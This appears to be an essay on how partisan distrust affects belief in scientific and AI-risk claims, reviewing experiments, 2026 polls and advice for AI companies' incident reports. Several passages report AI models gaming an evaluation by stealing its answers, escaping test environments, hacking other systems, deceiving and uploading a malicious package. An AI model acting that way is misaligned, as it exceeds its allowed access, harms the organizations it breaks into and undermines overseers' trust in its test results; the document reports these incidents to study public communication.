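The science journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) describes an experiment on 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. A random half were told about the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. The table shows how much learning of the endorsement changed people's answers, in standard deviations.

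| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Nature is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Asked for Nature's article on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Believe that at least 90% of climate scientists agree on human-caused climate change | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |

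Trump supporters who knew about the endorsement trusted Nature much less and scientists generally a little less. When Zhang offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants, they were also less likely to ask for Nature's (23%, compared with 37% of Trump supporters who did not know about the endorsement).

But Trump supporters who knew about the endorsement were not significantly less likely than those who didn't to believe an unrelated scientific statement. Everyone read a quotation, attributed to Nature, that 97% of climate scientists agree that climate change is real and caused by humans. As with the Fox News viewers who watched CNN, distrust may have affected what people chose to read more than what they believed once they had read it.

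However, this is weak evidence that findings remain persuasive despite distrust. The experiment could have missed a drop of up to about 0.16 standard deviations. Many people also already had firm views on climate change, and if the quotation persuaded no Trump supporters to begin with, the endorsement couldn't have made it less persuasive. A report about an unfamiliar AI system would be a better test.

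Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that Nature had endorsed Biden lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure it had. Zhang points out that we would expect this if they were learning something new about the journal. But their trust in Nature's knowledge fell more than their trust in its fairness, which is odd if they had learned only that it was biased. Perhaps they thought that anyone who preferred Biden must have poor judgment, or were just annoyed.

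People can attribute political leanings to a scientist who hasn't endorsed anybody. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018) showed 808 Americans part of an op-ed by a fictional scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson. It described the risks of marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather, and recommended no policy. On a five-point scale, people rated Wilson 0.46 points more conservative when he warned about marijuana than when he warned about flu, and 0.25 points more liberal when he warned about climate change. On average, they still placed him near the middle.

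His credibility was also lower on the two controversial subjects than on flu, by 0.56 points out of 8 for marijuana and 0.33 for climate change. People's guesses about his politics did not explain these average differences, possibly because the guesses had opposite effects on conservatives and liberals. When he warned about marijuana, seeing him as conservative made him more credible to conservatives and less credible to liberals.

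A researcher who warns that AI will increase inequality might seem more liberal than one who warns about hacking, though nobody seems to have tested this. Some conservatives may assume that both are liberals. *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* reports that the share of conservative Republicans who saw scientists as liberal rose from 28% in 2009 to 42% in 2014. Most Americans saw scientists as neither liberal nor conservative. The article also notes that there is no solid evidence that scientists distort their research to serve a liberal agenda.

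A scientist's party seems to affect judgments of competence less than other judgments. *Public perception of scientists* (Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum, 2023) reports a March 2020 experiment in which 1,005 Americans compared imaginary scientists for a post advising local government. The scientists' party mattered less when respondents rated qualifications than when they made other judgments. Respondents trusted scientists who worked in industry less when judging whether they cared about the public interest. People may therefore distrust a company researcher's account of what a system did less than her opinion on whether the company should release it.

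### Which claims about AI are most exposed to distrust?

Imagine that one article contains four claims:

- A developer's logs show that its AI system broke into another company's server.
- The system completed 70 of 100 tasks on a hacking benchmark, which is a standard set of tests for comparing AI systems.
- A researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at 10%.
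- The same researcher calls for a pause in AI development.

The logged incident is probably the least exposed, because people who don't depend on the Times or on each other can confirm it. Take the two readers from the earlier example who both start with a 20% belief in the break-in, one of whom sees little bias in the Times and the other a lot. Suppose the developer then confirms the incident, and both readers think it is heavily biased against admitting such things (*b* = 0.8, *d* = 0). Then the hacked company, which both think is probably fair (*b* = 0.2, *d* = 0.5), confirms it too. With *e* at 0.8 for every source, the model gives these results:

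| Sources so far | Reader who sees little bias in the Times | Reader who sees much bias in the Times | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Times | 45% | 23% | 22 |
| The Times and the developer | 88% | 73% | 15 |
| The Times, the developer and the hacked company | 97% | 92% | 5 |

These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on what the readers think the developer wants. If they suspect it likes to advertise how powerful its systems are (*b* = 0.8, *d* = 1), its confirmation moves them only to 50% and 26%, about as far apart as before.

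This problem is worse for the benchmark result, because a high score is good publicity. Outside researchers can often repeat the test, and then readers don't have to rely on the developer's honesty. But most readers don't know whether a score of 70 out of 100 is alarming, so they have to trust somebody to interpret it. They may accept the score and still doubt that it means anything outside the test.

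Nothing comparable can yet confirm the extinction estimate. If other researchers give similar figures, a skeptic can reply that they share the same assumptions. The readers who differed by 22 points after the Times's report would have little reason to narrow that gap. Of the four claims, this one seems the most likely to be affected by distrust of the expert.

Readers may reject the researcher's call for a pause for reasons unrelated to trust, such as competition with China. The larger danger is that the call will make them doubt her other claims. Once they know she wants a pause, they may suspect that she would have found something alarming in the logs no matter what was in them.

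The Nature experiment shows that this kind of damage to a source's reputation can be large, but endorsing a candidate is more partisan than supporting a policy. Zhang's own summary, *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, points out that policy advocacy does not necessarily reduce scientists' credibility, even on climate change. A call for a pause would probably do less damage than an endorsement.

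This ordering is an inference. It fits the polls, in which majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking while Republicans were less likely than Democrats to see a high risk of extinction. But the polls did not vary who made the claim, and people can think extinction unlikely for reasons unrelated to trust.

Climate change shows that independent confirmation doesn't always settle a partisan disagreement. Anyone can check temperature records, and many separate groups of scientists have done so, yet Americans still disagree by party about what is warming the planet. A reader who thinks all the scientists are on the same side will treat their agreement as one opinion. Something similar could happen with AI if Republicans came to think that developers, safety researchers and the press were all pushing for the same law, or if Democrats came to think that companies and the government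 were hiding incidents together.

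## What the evidence implies for how AI companies communicate

When an AI system does something dangerous, the company that built it usually has the best records of what happened. Journalists and safety researchers often depend on those records, so anyone who distrusts the company has a reason to doubt their accounts too. An AI company that wants people to believe what it says about AI risk has to consider its own reputation as well as that of the newspaper reporting it.

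### What each party thinks of the companies

The 2026 Axios Harris poll found a 12-point party gap in OpenAI's reputation but only a 1-point gap in Anthropic's. Axios reports that Anthropic ranked 15th among the 100 most visible brands in America and OpenAI ranked 68th.

These ratings may no longer describe what people think of Anthropic. The pollster collected them between February 13 and March 3 (Axios, 2026), and the Trump administration penalized Anthropic on February 27, so most people probably gave their ratings before the penalties. The poll had not included Anthropic before (Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The samples are also small, with about 325 people rating each company. If 120 of them came from each party and their scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the party gap would be uncertain by about 5 points either way.

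The penalties followed a dispute over military use of Anthropic's Claude models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had demanded broader access, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports that Hegseth then said he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", according to Fox News' *Anthropic's political footprint emerges after Trump blacklisting*.

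ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 adults that the technology think tank commissioned two days before the penalties. Republicans who had heard of the dispute were closely divided, with 44% saying that penalizing Anthropic was necessary for national security and 39% calling it government overreach. Among Democrats who had heard of the dispute, 57% called penalizing the company overreach.

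About ten days after the penalties, the parties looked much further apart. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Democrats sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 78% to 4%, and Republicans with Hegseth over Anthropic by 62% to 14%. The gap between the parties in support for Anthropic's side grew from 18 points in the first poll to 64 in the second. Some of that increase must come from the wording, because the second poll asked people to choose between a company and a named member of Trump's cabinet.

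In the February survey, 65% of Republicans agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government objects. Many of them must have later sided against a company that acted on this principle. They may have been following Trump, but some Trump voters told Change Research their reason was that a company that takes government money should not dictate terms.

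Neither poll asked whether people believe what Anthropic reports about its own systems. Later polls on the companies' general standing don't answer that question either, but they are discouraging. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) describes a May survey of 1,566 voters, who viewed Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI negatively by margins of 20 to 42 points. That result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's high rank in the Harris poll, unless the dispute did great damage to the company's reputation or the people who know it well enough to rate it are unusually friendly to it.

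People also distrust the companies' motives. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities thought AI companies encourage the use of AI to gain power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they do so to advance science and medicine.

Democrats are significantly less likely than Republicans to trust technology companies to develop AI responsibly, according to The Harris Poll (2026). But a Republican who accepts OpenAI's word that a new model is safe might still suspect the company's motives when it calls for regulation.

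### Two ways to hear an executive's warning

According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei and other company heads said they called for a slowdown in September 2026 to let government regulation catch up. Amodei wrote that the industry's leaders "owe it to humanity to try".

A listener could take an AI company's warning about its own product as a statement against interest. Calling the product a danger to humanity may frighten customers and invite lawsuits and regulation, so the chief executive would be unlikely to say so unless he believed it. The listener could also take the warning as advertising, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful and therefore worth buying. Or the warning could seem like a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, since large developers can afford licenses and audits that would ruin a small competitor. In *Big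 Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, Hallas (2026) reports that critics suspect the safety campaign is meant to sideline American companies that favor open-source models, which other people can download and modify.

The choice between these readings greatly affects how much a warning persuades. In the earlier worked example, a claim from a heavily biased source raised a reader's belief from 20% to 69% if the bias ran against the claim, but only to 23% if it ran in favor. A reader who is unsure which way the bias runs would be persuaded little more than one who assumes it favors the claim. On the same figures, he would have to be about 96% confident that any bias the executive has runs against the warning for it to raise his belief to even 50%. These figures also assume that the source probably knows the answer, and nobody knows that much about whether AI will cause human extinction.

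Josh Hammer, a conservative columnist, took the cynical view in Townhall (2026) a few days after Trump's "hoax" remark. He compared fear of AI to the Salem witch trials and pandemic lockdowns, and accused Musk of "anticompetitive regulatory capture". He summarized the industry's message as a promise to destroy people's jobs and perhaps humanity, followed by a request for their trust. He still thought that some specific rules were necessary and that AI models should not tell a troubled teenager how to harm herself.

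Hammer also suggested that Harvard Business School use Amodei and Altman as a case study in how not to sell a product. If Hammer is right, their warnings are poor advertising, which makes it more likely that the warnings are sincere. But a sincere executive can still benefit from the rules he proposes, and outsiders can't easily tell how much that benefit affects his judgment.

Executives could show that they mean their warnings by giving something up. Anthropic risked a $200 million contract when it refused Hegseth's terms, which is much better evidence of conviction than an essay. Yet most Republicans sided against it, and some may now see it as partisan. Such sacrifices can at most persuade people that an executive is sincere, and people may still dislike the political views they believe the executive sincerely holds.

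Most Americans don't know these executives well enough to judge them as individuals. In October, 65% were unfamiliar with Altman and 83% with Amodei, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). To most listeners, a warning from Amodei is just a warning from someone who runs an AI company. Musk is the exception, and his net favorability was −20 among all adults but +31 among Republicans, so he might seem the ideal person to warn Republicans.

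Amodei doubts that publicity will help. According to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), in August he called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades. He thought one of the few things that could restore trust was "actually curing cancer". In Toscano and Stone's survey, only 38% of voters agreed with Altman's optimism about scientific progress, so cheerful statements are not an obvious substitute for warnings.

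### Executives' warnings and the Hugging Face incident

The research firm Engagious tested reactions to both warnings and an actual incident in conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026. It held separate groups for men and women and used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen.

The script in the first round, on July 28 and 29, cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, even though one of the three was popular with Republicans. But both groups supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems for risks, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for crises. Their support did not depend on whether they feared a catastrophe.

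Meanwhile, more details came out about OpenAI's models and Hugging Face. MF Strategies' newsletter, *The Impact*, summarized a Fortune report that the models had run tens of thousands of automated actions during testing to steal the answers to an evaluation. Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with a simple account of how a model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.

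Engagious tested the new script on August 13 and 20 and reported a "sizable persuasive effect" among conservatives as well as liberals. Claims about future dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

The inference account would explain this well. In July, participants had to trust three executives' judgment about the future. In August, they heard a technical claim about something that had already happened, which OpenAI had admitted and the hacked company could confirm. But the focus groups are weak evidence for that explanation:

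- Focus groups are small, and the published summary does not give the number of participants.
- Engagious did not assign people at random to hear one script or the other, so the August groups may simply have been easier to persuade.
- The script changed in other ways. It replaced an argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanizing, which did better, and it openly acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction.
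- The aim was to find a message that would win support for safety rules. Engagious also tested an optimistic script against regulation, which participants found weak, but its authors may have put less work into it.

A proper experiment would randomly assign people to read an executive's warning, an account of the incident, both, or neither. Detecting a 10-point difference between two versions would take about 390 people from each party per version, which a large AI company could easily afford.

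Even if the incident persuades people, they could conclude too much from it. When an AI system breaks into a server to cheat on a test, this shows that it can get around some safeguards and that its developer failed to prevent it, but not that it could or would kill everyone. Engagious's participants mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and they may have filled gaps in the evidence with what they had seen in films. A company that wants people to have accurate beliefs, rather than to be as alarmed or as supportive as possible, should explain how much the incident shows about larger dangers.

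### Other advice and the evidence behind it

The Seismic Foundation advises campaigners to talk about concrete, present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. This method prevents people from calling everything important, but it only ranks messages against each other. A message about extinction could finish last and still raise concern, as the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did.

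Extinction ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the paper's abstract it was the weakest across all demographics. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. The test took place in October 2025, before the Hugging Face incident gave people a concrete example of an AI system escaping its developer's control. Campaigners may therefore now be able to discuss loss of control in concrete terms.

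Seismic's question, what would make people act (for example, by signing a petition), also suits campaigners better than companies. An AI company that talked about jobs because the topic motivates people, while privately worrying more about loss of control, would mislead the public about its own views.

Other advice concerns tone. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna Roniger describes an experiment from her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one about efforts to prevent it, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated extinction risk 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of those who read nothing.

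Readers found the frightening article less credible, which partly offset its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. Only one article represented each tone, so something other than tone could have caused the differences, and Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. In a comment on the study, she says Republicans saw more risk than Democrats but supported regulation less. Her questions came from 2023 polls, and Pew also found Republicans more worried that year.

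Some communicators recommend telling people how many experts agree, or how many people on their own side do. An experiment with about 1,630 Americans compared these approaches on the subject of nuclear power. Some participants learned that 65% of scientists favored expanding nuclear energy, while others learned the level of support among members of their own party or the opposing one. People who saw the scientists' figure raised their estimates of scientific agreement, though conservatives raised theirs less. People who saw their own party's figure lowered their estimates of agreement within their party, which the researchers thought resembled a backfire effect.

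A simpler explanation is that people were correcting their guesses. If a Democrat guesses that half of Democrats favor nuclear power and then learns that the true figure is about 40%, she ought to lower her estimate. Everyone in the experiment also received some figure, so there was no comparison group that went without one. The results show that people can learn how many scientists agree, but they give little reason to believe that mentioning a person's party is harmful. On the risk of extinction from AI, however, experts disagree too much for a company to honestly cite a consensus.

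Campaigners on AI risk also advise experts not to comment publicly on unrelated political disputes. A researcher who attacks one party over immigration may lose half her audience, give opponents an excuse to ignore her and make concern about AI look partisan. This advice comes mostly from experience, but an experiment supports it indirectly, finding that Nature's endorsement of Biden reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal. Skeptics reply that audiences guess an expert's politics anyway and may resent her for hiding them.

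*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) gives the opposite advice. It argues that a partisan champion does not damage an issue that is already popular, and that Trump has retreated on unpopular policies under intense partisan criticism. The evidence is a handful of examples, which concern pressure on politicians rather than belief in a factual claim. A partisan champion can also put off the other party, as in the experiments on COVID-19 vaccines, where Trump's endorsement made Democrats less willing to take one. A campaign group might accept that risk to pass a law, but the risk is greater for a company that needs both parties to believe its next incident report.

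### Tailoring messages to each party

If conservatives distrust technology executives, one remedy is to use other messengers. In July 2026, Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project aimed at Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative organizer who helped build the Tea Party movement, said in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom* (Shapira) that even trillions of dollars from big technology companies would probably not move opinion much, because Americans don't trust those companies.

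Tailoring messages about AI risk to each party can itself look partisan or manipulative. Suppose a company emphasizes China when it talks to Republicans and inequality when it talks to Democrats. Republicans who see both versions learn that the company chose its message to suit them. They may reasonably conclude that they would have heard something alarming whatever the facts were, which makes the message weaker evidence of the risk. Journalists can easily put the two versions side by side, and the company's critics have good reason to help them.

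Tailoring arguments to people's values may not make them much more persuasive. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI chatbot fact-checked each person's specific claim, using arguments tailored either to the information behind it or to the person's values. Both approaches reduced belief in the claim, with no significant difference between them. The experiments concerned elections, so they are only indirect evidence about AI risk, but they suggest that answering a person's actual doubts may account for most of the persuasive effect.

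Some tailoring of a message to its audience is harmless. A company can use an example from farming to explain a break-in to a farming magazine, and it can answer questions about China when conservatives ask them. A reasonable test is whether the company would be comfortable publishing every version on the same page. Every version should have the same facts, stated probabilities and policy position.

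### Five practices

Nobody seems to have tested the following practices on an AI company's own reports and compared how supporters of each party react. The table shows what kind of evidence supports each practice and an experiment that would provide stronger evidence.

| Practice | Support | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| Publish incident reports with checkable detail | Indirect | Describe one incident with and without dates, logs and the victim's name |
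| Get outside verification | Indirect | Vary whether nobody, a paid auditor or the hacked company confirms the report |
| Brief outlets across the spectrum | Experimental for exposure to news, reasoned for briefings | Brief conservative outlets in randomly chosen cities, then survey residents |
| Separate findings from policy requests | Indirect | Attach a call for a new law to half the copies of a report |
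| State uncertainty | Reasoned, with one indirect hint | Give the same forecast as a flat claim, a single probability or a range |

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, is a good example of the first practice. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

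Outsiders can check parts of the report. The affected organizations can look for signs of the break-ins, and the repository's operators can look for the package. The report also contains an admission that embarrasses Anthropic, which should make it more persuasive to people who expect companies to hide their failures. Young and de-Wit's experiments support this prediction, although they used British participants and fictional sources.

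The report is less convincing where it favors the company. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal anything in these four incidents, but readers mostly have to take its word for that. Anthropic could let outside researchers examine the models' full records, with security-sensitive details removed. Any such report should also give the number of tests, because four break-ins in 50 tests would mean something very different from four in 50,000.

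Outside verification helps only if people trust the verifier and think it is independent. In the ITIF survey, an independent scientific or ethics board was the most trusted institution on AI decisions, but only 22% of adults chose it, compared with 14% for AI companies, and 25% weren't sure whom to trust. Readers may not see an auditor as independent if the company pays it. The hacked organization is a better source because it has its own records and no obvious reason to protect the developer. Government testers could help too, though Democrats may doubt them under Trump and Republicans may doubt them under his successor.

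AI companies have reason to brief outlets across the political spectrum because people's views depend partly on which news reaches them. Fox News viewers changed some of their views when Broockman and Kalla paid them to watch CNN, partly because CNN reported facts that Fox had left out. Most of Engagious's participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident weeks after OpenAI acknowledged it, so they could hardly have been rejecting the news. A company can't make a conservative outlet run a story, but it can send the same documents to Fox News, the Times and local papers at the same time and answer their questions equally. It should also encourage them to investigate for themselves, since readers have little reason to treat several stories that repeat one press release as independent confirmation.

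Companies can separate findings from policy requests by describing what a system did in one document and what they want Congress to do in another, preferably with different authors. A reader who opposes licenses can then accept the finding without seeming to endorse them. The benefit is uncertain, since a policy request probably reduces trust in a source less than an endorsement like Nature's does. The document with the findings should still include a sentence disclosing the company's position. If Anthropic left that sentence out of an incident report and readers discovered a week later that it was lobbying for a law based on the report, they might trust the report less than if they had been told at the start.

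Engagious's first round suggests that companies lose little by discussing specific safety rules separately from the risk of catastrophe, since participants supported such rules whether or not they feared one. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general.

The recommendation to state uncertainty has the weakest support. Roniger found that readers thought the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one. This hints that one-sided alarm reduces credibility, but the two articles differed in more than their confidence. The main reason to state uncertainty is to keep later warnings credible. If an executive announces that AI will eliminate most office jobs within two years and it doesn't, listeners have a good reason to discount his next warning, even if it is about something his company has observed.

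Caution can also mislead readers, because someone who thinks AI companies love to boast about dangerous systems could take a heavily qualified report as a sign that little happened. A company can reduce this problem by qualifying only the statements that are in doubt. Anthropic can be certain that its model uploaded the package, fairly confident that the model had evidence its surroundings were real, and quite unsure whether a more capable model would do the same.
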